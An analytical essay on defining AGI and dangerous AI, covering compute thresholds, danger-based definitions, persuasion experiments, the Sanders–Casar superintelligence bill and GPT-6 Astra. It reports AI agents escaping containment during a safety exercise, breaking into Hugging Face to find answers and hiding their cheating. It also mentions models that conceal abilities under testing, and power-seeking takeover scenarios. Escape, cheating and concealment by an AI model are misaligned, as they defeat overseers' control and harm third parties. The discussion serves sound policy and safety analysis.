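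This part is easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead. Choosing the test text is harder. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two curves because each company measures loss on its own data. If OpenAI shared its private code as a common test, its rivals could train on it, and the test would no longer be fair. Ivanov's method avoids this by using only text that appeared after developers finished collecting the models' training data. An independent tester could do the same for unreleased models if the companies gave it access straight after pretraining.

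Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, would rather limit compute directly. He argues that if the cap were on the models themselves, companies would keep accumulating better algorithms, and progress could jump as soon as the cap ended. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

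## Defining AI by the danger it could pose

Regulators care about training compute and pretraining loss mainly because they are rough indicators of what a model will be able to do. A more direct approach is to set the threshold at dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, whether or not the system matches people at anything else.

The argument for defining AI by the danger it could pose is that a catastrophe may require only a few abilities, which AI may acquire long before it matches humans at every task. Suppose severe harm requires three abilities, each far above the human level, and a machine has all three by 2030 but can't handle objects as well as a person until 2040. A government that waits for human-level AI would then respond ten years after the machine became dangerous.

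This example depends on the machine's abilities being uneven. If a machine improved evenly and reached the human level at everything in 2028, it would meet the same threshold two years before it became dangerous, because matching people at the three abilities would not be enough to make it dangerous. A human-level definition can therefore be met before the danger arrives, but nobody can rely on that. Requiring "most" tasks instead of all would make the warning earlier but would not tie it to the tasks that matter.

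### Which abilities would be enough

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six strategically important tasks: improving one's own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and producing wealth. A system that is good enough at one of them has what he calls a "superpower". The list leaves out art, humour, friendship, manual skill and most other everyday activities. Self-improvement matters most, since a machine that could greatly improve its own intelligence could then acquire the other five abilities.

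Bostrom suspected that creating a machine with even one of the six superpowers was as hard as solving AI in general, and he was unsure whether a machine could have some of them for long without gaining the rest. If he was right, a threshold based on strategic abilities would be reached only slightly before one based on general intelligence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), combines strategic abilities with two conditions about how a system uses them. His argument concerns systems with:

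- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as science, engineering, persuasion, and military or political strategy
- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world
- strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

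A system could meet all three conditions without being conscious or able to cook, drive or comfort a friend. But the last two conditions exclude tools that only carry out requests, such as a program that designs weapons on request but makes no plans, however much harm its user could do. This suits Carlsmith's purpose, because he was writing about AI that seeks power for itself, but a law on dangerous AI would also have to cover misuse.

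*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) develops the scientific route from Karnofsky's earlier definition of transformative AI. It describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and it could lack any ability that research doesn't need, such as running a restaurant or winning an election. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI. He thinks PASTA could cure diseases, but he worries that it could also cause disasters, because it could bring decades of new technology within a few years and the systems might have aims of their own. The definition is still demanding because research includes laboratory work, which would require capable robots unless the definition lets people do it.

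Andrew Critch and David Krueger define dangerous AI by its effect, not by the tasks it can do. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), they call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed that they should. They suggest that any one of three abilities might be enough: doing science and engineering without human help, copying itself faster than people can contain it, and social skill. A system that relied on copying itself might not be able to hold a conversation or do a single human job. It would not need plans or goals either, so the definition covers some systems that Carlsmith's excludes.

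Prepotence is a very high standard. An AI that killed 20 million people before engineers shut it down would not be prepotent, because people had stopped it. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) covers such cases. Bostrom's book concentrates on a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala argues that a "major strategic advantage", enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, is sufficient cause for worry. He illustrates that level of risk with a threshold of ten million deaths. An AI might gain this advantage from one crucial ability, such as cyberwarfare, without being superintelligent. It would not need to be able to govern anyone or keep power stations running afterwards.

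### Persuasion and hacking

Persuasion is on both Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists, and researchers have compared AI with human experts at it in unusual detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for an assigned position, and the researchers then measured the participants' attitudes. The human persuaders were professional canvassers, world championship debaters, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and ordinary people. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

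In the first two experiments, AI shifted attitudes by 13.9 percentage points compared with a control group. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's. None of the 318 human persuaders in those experiments did better than the AI. Some debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments, which reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, had an effect 5.9 points smaller than AI's.

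The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI was therefore better than experts at this kind of persuasion while it was still far from human-level by most job-based definitions. Even Claude Fable 5.2, a much later model, failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Persuasion may not require a large model. Research with nearly 77,000 people found that developers could fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive commercial ones (University of Oxford, 2025). A limit on training compute would miss such models.

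Much of the advantage came from speed. The AI sent messages of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to send 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Extra speed can make an AI more influential even if, as Chalmers stipulates, it does not make the AI more intelligent.

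These results are a long way from the ability to manipulate a whole society. Among participants who replied when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were paid to take part and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's political messages that much attention.

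Hacking is another ability that does not depend on being good at most human jobs. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to look for answers to an assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. The agents needed only an assignment and enough skill at getting around barriers, not a desire for power.

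### AI research as a threshold

Automating AI research would be dangerous indirectly, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and leave less time to prepare for each. A threshold based on automated AI research can ignore almost all human abilities except those needed to think of experiments, write code, run tests and interpret the results.

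One could set the threshold by the share of research work that AI does or by how much it speeds up research, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half goes to work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same project takes 55% of the time, so output rises by about 80%, and even instant coding would only double it. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a model of such bottlenecks to interpret the growth in Anthropic's code output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

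A company could therefore automate most of its coding without making progress much faster. Conversely, AI could make researchers far more productive while people still did an essential part of the work. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The report also relied on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

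METR made its own estimate in November, using Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is less informative about work with unclear goals. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

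Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting expected progress makes the warning earlier, which is the main purpose of a danger threshold. But it also makes the warning depend on a company's forecast about its own unreleased models, which outsiders have little evidence to challenge.

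### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026 defines artificial superintelligence by either human-level ability or danger. According to their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, AI qualifies if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people over "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. AI also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

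The wording changed before the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Changing "match" to "beat" makes little difference, since few systems will exactly equal people. "Most" is clearer than "a broad range", because six domains out of twenty might be a broad range but are not most.

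In both versions, the human-match test sets "superintelligence" at about the level that others call AGI. Morris and colleagues' common definition of AGI also does not require AI to exceed humans by a large margin. By contrast, Bostrom requires superintelligence to greatly exceed humans, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires AI to be smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Roll Call notes that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI.

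The bill's standard is even lower than that of some definitions of AGI. Suppose a system outperforms a well-educated adult in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains but cannot form long-term memories. It could be a superintelligence under the bill even though it isn't AGI by their definition. The bill apparently doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. Its standard comes close to the usual meaning of superintelligence only if those humans are the best specialists in each field.

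*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban's target as "machines humans cannot control". The human-match test does not mention control, so it would also cover a machine that people could switch off at any time. The table applies each test to hypothetical systems. The last column covers the bill's further ban on systems with any "precursor" trait.

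| System | Beats humans in most domains | Could disempower humanity | Has a precursor trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, better than most adults at most mental work, but only answers one request at a time | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Strategist, far above everyone at planning, persuasion and hacking, but poor at other tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research program that designs better AI models and can do little else | No | Not yet | Yes |
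| Spam filter | No | No | No |

On its own, the human-match test would ban the office assistant and allow the strategist, while the disempowerment test would do the opposite. The sponsors could defend banning the assistant by arguing that a different harness might turn it into an agent that works for weeks without supervision. That concern is reasonable and is probably why the summary mentions modification. But the human-match test is then a rough substitute for a test of danger, and it would still allow the strategist.

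An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is narrower. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a proposed federal programme to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. If a system must have all three traits, neither the assistant nor the strategist qualifies. This avoids restricting a harmless assistant, but it brings back the original problem of missing a dangerous system because its abilities are too narrow.

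### The precursor traits

The ban on precursors probably covers many more systems than either definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is hacking, and Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and self-modification.

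These traits capture what makes AI dangerous better than a comparison with people does, and they would cover the research program in the table before it produced anything worse. But the published descriptions give no minimum level for most of them. GPT-4.5 deceived judges in a Turing test by persuading them that it was human. If that much deception is enough, a language model that a developer has told to play an ordinary person already has a forbidden trait.

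The sponsors' statements suggest the ban would apply immediately. When they introduced the bill, they said today's models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes the bill would outlaw models that leading companies are developing now. This is a fair reading, although a court might interpret "automate" more strictly than the sponsors did. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs.

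The bill also sets a threshold based on training compute, which requires no judgment about a system's abilities. According to Stan, it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. That bill would have to define the term, since Reason found that the September bill uses it once without defining it.

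### Defences, access and aims

How much harm an AI's ability can do depends on the defences against it. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is less dangerous once their owners have repaired the flaws it can find. The same model could therefore meet a disempowerment test one year and fail it the next. Critch and Krueger accept this, since they define a system as prepotent only in relation to the people who exist when someone deploys it. This is sensible for a warning, just as a flood warning should depend on the height of the sea wall. It is harder to defend in a criminal law, because a developer can't know how well others will have protected themselves. A regulator could reduce the problem by stating which defences a test should assume.

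The danger an AI poses also depends on its access to people and systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms control who can message their users, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Supporters of danger-based definitions can reply that access is much easier to change than ability. A company can connect a model to the internet in an afternoon, and thieves who copied the model could ignore the company's restrictions. These supporters would therefore judge a system by what it could do with the access someone might plausibly give it.

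A very capable system may also have harmless aims. Carlsmith's own estimates show how much can depend on them. In 2021 he thought it 65% likely that systems meeting his three conditions would be feasible and affordable by 2070. He then estimated the chance of each further step to catastrophe, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

- strong incentives to build such systems, 80%
- much greater difficulty in building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to deploy, 40%
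- high-impact power-seeking by some deployed systems, 65%
- disempowerment of roughly all of humanity, 40%
- an existential catastrophe as a result, 95%.

Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, but in both cases he thought such systems, if built, probably would not lead to this catastrophe.

Critch and Krueger likewise distinguish prepotent AI from misaligned prepotent AI. They still think the ability deserves its own name, because once people cannot stop a system, they cannot correct a mistake about its aims. Users can also supply bad aims. These replies justify close scrutiny of capable systems but don't show that every such system should be permanently illegal.

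The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar distinction in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary and supports an AI agency, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI. He considers such a ban too broad, too focused on hypothetical risks and based on a naive view of how hard it is to benchmark AI. He prefers a rule that Anthony Aguirre drafted. Under that rule, developers could build systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could align, control and oversee them.

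Aguirre's rule also helps when danger is hard to prove. The only conclusive evidence that an AI can disempower humanity would be that it had done so, and by then nobody could enforce the law. Definitions based on economic growth can apply too late for a similar reason. Uncertainty would favour the developer if a regulator had to prove that a system is dangerous, but Aguirre's rule makes it count against the developer.

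The usual answer is to test the component abilities separately before releasing a model to the public. Testers can check whether it can plan for weeks, deceive its supervisors or break into a practice network. These tests can overstate the danger, because a model with every component ability might be unable to combine them. They can also understate it, because a model that noticed the test might hide what it could do. The Hugging Face incident is another reason for caution because it began as a safety exercise.

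Reason objects in principle to banning systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. But governments already restrict explosives before anyone sets them off, and Sanders and Casar compare their bill's penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker as a guide to enforcement, because an inspector can weigh enriched uranium but nobody has a measure of the ability to disempower humanity. The lack of a measure matters more because the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

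A narrower law could use quantities that people can estimate. For AI research, it might forbid a company from letting AI speed up progress to more than three times the rate of a stated earlier period. METR's November estimate suggests that an outside evaluator can at least attempt such a measurement if the company opens its records.

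## Which human abilities the definition needs

Taken literally, "any task a human can do" covers all human abilities, including judging whether milk has gone off and buttoning a toddler's coat. Definitions based on danger deliberately leave most of them out.

AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) discusses which human characteristics an AI must reproduce to count as human-level. People usually don't care whether it looks human, and some jobs matter little too. For example, AI Impacts expects it to make hardly any difference if AI can't fully replace waiters only because a few customers prefer human ones. It concludes that requiring AI to replace people in every economically useful skill is too strict.

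Whether a faculty matters depends on what someone is trying to predict. For each faculty, the table indicates whether a machine's lack of it would prevent each of three outcomes. An asterisk marks an inference that does not come from a published argument.

| Faculty | Full automation of work | Intelligence explosion | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell and touch | Needed in some jobs* | Not needed* | Not needed* |
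| Manual skill | Needed for many jobs on Nilsson's list | Not needed to design machines, by Good's argument | Not needed, by Sotala's argument about cyberwarfare |
| Feeling emotions | Not needed if the machine responds well to other people's* | Not needed* | Not needed, and a lack of compassion could add to the danger* |
| Consciousness | Not needed if only performance counts, as Morris and colleagues argue | Not needed, since Chalmers's argument considers only behaviour | Not needed under Carlsmith's conditions |
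| Social acceptance as a human | Needed in a few jobs, which AI Impacts would ignore | Not needed* | Useful for deception but not for hacking* |
| Vision | Needed in most jobs* | Needed for some research* | Not needed for hacking* |
| Long-term memory | Needed, though written notes may replace it* | Needed less, since each machine can pass on results to the next* | Needed for long plans, though notes may replace it* |
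| Learning on the job | Needed, which is why Nilsson wanted "educable" systems | Needed, because research deals with the unknown* | Needed if people change their defences* |

### Doing a task without the human faculty

Defenders of the standard can reply that it requires a machine to perform tasks, not to have human faculties. A machine doesn't need a nose to find a gas leak, because a detector works better. Touch has also turned out to matter less than some engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he thought putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. He then visited the company Physical Intelligence and learned that its robots did both using only cameras. To train the robots, a person steers one through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns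 from the recordings.

This reply addresses the demand for human senses but not the demand for every human task. The definition would still require a robot to spread peanut butter, whichever sense it used, and a machine that couldn't do so might still design better AI systems than any engineer.

Having feelings is a separate ability from recognising and responding to other people's. Morris and colleagues note that emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive, which is a reason for the definition to require the second ability but not the first. The same goes for manipulation, since a machine can predict that a message will frighten people without being afraid itself.

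Anyone who thinks some job requires consciousness would have to say which job. Consciousness matters far more to whether people could wrong the machine by mistreating it, a question the table does not cover.

Long-term memory and learning on the job are much harder to dismiss. Every workplace has its own clients, rules and unreliable equipment, and an employee who forgot them overnight would need the same instructions every morning. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025, a serious gap for anyone forecasting automation. But machines may not have to remember things the way people do. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes a robot test in which each model practises a task five times. The testers then keep only the notes and code it wrote, and it starts every scored attempt from a copy of those files.

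### Why the threshold comes late

Including unneeded abilities in a definition can do harm if AI acquires them at different times from the important ones, as AI Impacts expects. In its view, by the time a machine reaches human level in the last of its skills to get there, it will be much better than people at many others, so it may seem "very super-human" instead of human-level. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) gives the example of arithmetic, since any human-level AI built then would have been far better at it than people.

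If tᵢ is the year in which AI matches people at ability i, then AI meets the standard in year

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Adding an ability to the list can make T later but never earlier, so a single irrelevant ability can decide the date. Suppose AI matches people at one new ability each year from 2027 to 2035, and its speed at each then doubles every year. If the list contains only those nine abilities, AI meets the standard in 2035, when it is 256 times as fast as people at the first. If the list also includes recognising smells, and AI doesn't match people at that until 2040, it meets the standard five years later, when it is 32 times as fast as people at the ninth ability and 8,192 times as fast at the first.

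One remedy would be to call a machine human-level when it is competitive with people overall, with strengths that make up for its weaknesses. AI Impacts rejects this because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope could count as superhuman. Yet a microscope has no chance of shaping the future or putting everyone out of work. AI Impacts keeps the stricter definition and warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets that standard.

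Lateness is less of a problem in a forecast of full automation, which is a late event by definition, but the standard can still be met too late. AI Impacts imagines an AI that gives slightly worse haircuts than people do, but so cheaply that it replaces every hairdresser. If this happened in every occupation, AI could replace all workers without being human-level.

The argument also assumes that AI's skills improve separately. If one advance in learning raised them all, the last would arrive soon after the first.

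### Counting only cognitive tasks

Many definitions avoid part of the problem by leaving out physical work, as Legg and Goertzel did from the start. Morris and colleagues also leave it out, though they accept that physical ability makes a system more general. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". This makes sense if the question is about intelligence, since a mathematician who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent.

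It is hard to separate mental abilities from physical ones, though. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains include telling musical notes apart, keeping a beat, reacting quickly and moving a mouse pointer accurately. It isn't obvious why hearing should count as a mental ability if touch doesn't. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. If so, developers would have to build robots to meet a definition that doesn't mention them.

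Morris and colleagues mention that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. That alone would be a poor reason to leave physical abilities out of the definition of AGI, because omitting them would make the definition easier to meet without making any machine more capable.

A forecast of full automation must cover physical work, which includes most farming, building, cleaning and nursing. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, among them dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. The Foresight Institute quotes his reply, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", which implies that human-level AI would be able to do them all.

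OpenAI's charter is less clear. Its phrase "most economically valuable work" seems to include physical work, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, so Morris and colleagues suspect that the company did not mean to include it.

### The coffee test

The best-known test that requires a body began as a prediction that no machine would ever pass it. In a 2007 interview quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He thought people need 10 or 20 years of life to learn everything involved, such as finding the kitchen in an unfamiliar house and recognising the coffee machine. Wozniak later became more hopeful and, according to Assembly Magazine, challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup.

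The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives a full set of rules for a "Wozniak Test":

1. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots.
2. It has to ring or knock, explain why it has come and wait for an invitation to enter.
3. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room.
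4. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

A developer could program most of these skills by hand, but it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. The Foresight Institute concludes that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn, which could also learn other household chores. It guesses that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

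The coffee test is a good measure of whether a machine can cope with an unfamiliar place, but it tests judgment and dexterity together. A robot that plans correctly but drops the cup fails, just like one that never finds the kitchen. Testers could test judgment separately by having the machine direct a person who follows its spoken instructions exactly.

Passing wouldn't prove much about other work either. Morris and colleagues make this point about five tasks that Gary Marcus proposed, such as working as a competent cook in any kitchen. They say that failing some of the tasks may show that a system isn't AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough to show that it is.

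### Whether seeing is separate from thinking

A definition limited to cognitive tasks must still address perception, because much office work involves reading charts, plans and photographs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Each question came in four versions, and the same five models had an average 85.8% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row.

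Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. A model that misreads a number on a chart will reach the wrong conclusion however well it reasons, so poor visual perception also limits performance on cognitive tasks.

The same study contains evidence that vision and reasoning are partly separate abilities. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent answers fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 points on visual ones. If extra reasoning hardly improves a model's vision, developers may be able to improve its vision without changing how it reasons.

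*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a more mixed pattern on 387 visual tasks. When models ran in a harness that let them work in many steps, the cases in which they misidentified an object, person or role fell from 181 to 147. The cases in which they mistook an overlap in a flat picture for a real alignment barely changed, falling from 102 to 101. Some perception errors therefore seem to depend on how a model examines a picture, while others do not. It is also hard to be sure that an error comes from perception, since a model can give a wrong answer about a picture because it misunderstood the task or reasoned badly (*HumanSightBench*, 2026).

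The 73% figure partly reflects the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that at least one model got wrong, and 58% of the final set include a picture. A language model also sorted the errors by cause, although a second model produced nearly the same figure.

People make mistakes on these questions too. They answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three out of four people solved. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested eleven strong models on 518 visual questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven models solved the same 261, and only two questions were too hard for nine or more of them. Current models can evidently see, but unreliably, and different models fail on different pictures.

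### Language models that control robots

Manual skill is further behind, but it is improving quickly. Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model made ten scored attempts, in new rooms, at each of ten household and light industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for almost half of its successes.

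No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. One task, which covers a small part of Wozniak's test, requires the robot to pour at least 150 ml of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%. The robot doesn't have to find a stranger's kitchen or ask how they like their coffee.

Real robots have improved as well. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture (Williams 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November.

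General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This suggests that general progress in AI can improve physical skills too, which weakens the argument that a human-level threshold must come late. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any internet-connected robot, much as they already operate software, but notes that they respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

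A simulated room is still much easier than a real workplace. Results also depend on how developers connect a model to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a trial in which six humanoid robots ran a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and completed 1,730 tasks, but two failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and stock. In December, robots folding a single towel were still newsworthy (DeGeurin, *Robots are finally folding towels*, 2026).

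### When the purpose doesn't settle the question

Which abilities a definition can leave out depends on what it is for. AI Impacts already treats cost this way. It distinguishes AI that matches people at any price, which is relevant to whether AI might acquire resources illegally, from AI that matches people while costing no more than they do, which is relevant to forecasts about jobs. A definition used to forecast full automation has to include manual work, but one used to warn about hacking can leave it out.

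People who agree about the purpose can still disagree about what it requires. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs better machines, but somebody has to build the chip factories. If people are willing to do that work, an intelligence explosion can start without skilled robots. If they refuse or can't keep up, how far it goes may depend on the machines' manual skill. A catastrophe raises the same problem. An AI could kill millions of people without robots, but if nobody was left to keep its power supply running, it would need robots to do it.

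One definition may also have to serve several purposes. A labour ministry and a security agency could use the same forecast of human-level AI, although the ministry needs to know when AI could match roofers and the agency when it could match hackers. If the definition includes roofing, the forecast date would be too late for the agency. Leaving roofing out would make the forecast useless to the ministry for much of the workforce. Separate thresholds would suit them better, but neither would mark the arrival of human-level AI.

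Other people want to know whether a machine has a mind like a person's, rather than to predict an outcome. For them, emotion and consciousness are among the abilities that matter most, even if neither affects jobs or safety.

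## Whether the definitions agree: GPT-6 Astra as a test case

In September 2026, executives, researchers and critics argued over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Because they were debating one system with published results, we can apply the rival definitions to the same evidence and see where the conclusions differ.

### The release and the claims

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and closed the briefing by welcoming them to the AGI era. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there". The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account posted benchmark results without using the term.

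Brockman had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

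Huang dropped these hedges on 6 September and posted that AGI had arrived. He had also declared AGI in March, defining it as the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). His September post did not mention that definition. Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang, whose company sold the chips that trained Astra, had a financial reason to make the claim.

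The AGI Society then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and many of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### The verdicts

The table covers the model released in September. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, so a verdict of "not met" may not hold for the newest systems.

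| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a general system, at any level | Met | They thought language models were already general in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues: Level 2, "Competent" | Untested | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults over an agreed set of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% in ten domains | Untested | No published score for Astra |
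| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a person | Untested | Strong results, but only in small games |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's Turing test | Untested | GPT-4.5 passed an easier version |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Untested | No ruling from their judges |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not met | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply | Not met | Even GPT-6.2 Astra could not load a simulated washing machine |
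| Cotra: economic growth ten times as fast | Not met so far | No such growth, and no sign that investors expect it |
| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Not met | Too many ordinary failures |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Met | OpenAI's own assessment |

The two thresholds that Astra met have little in common. One is so low that models had passed it three years earlier. The other, OpenAI's "Critical" level, leaves out most human abilities. Fried explains that a model reaches this level if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical". OpenAI set this threshold and judged the result itself, but it had a commercial reason to decide that Astra fell short, because the finding slowed the model's release.

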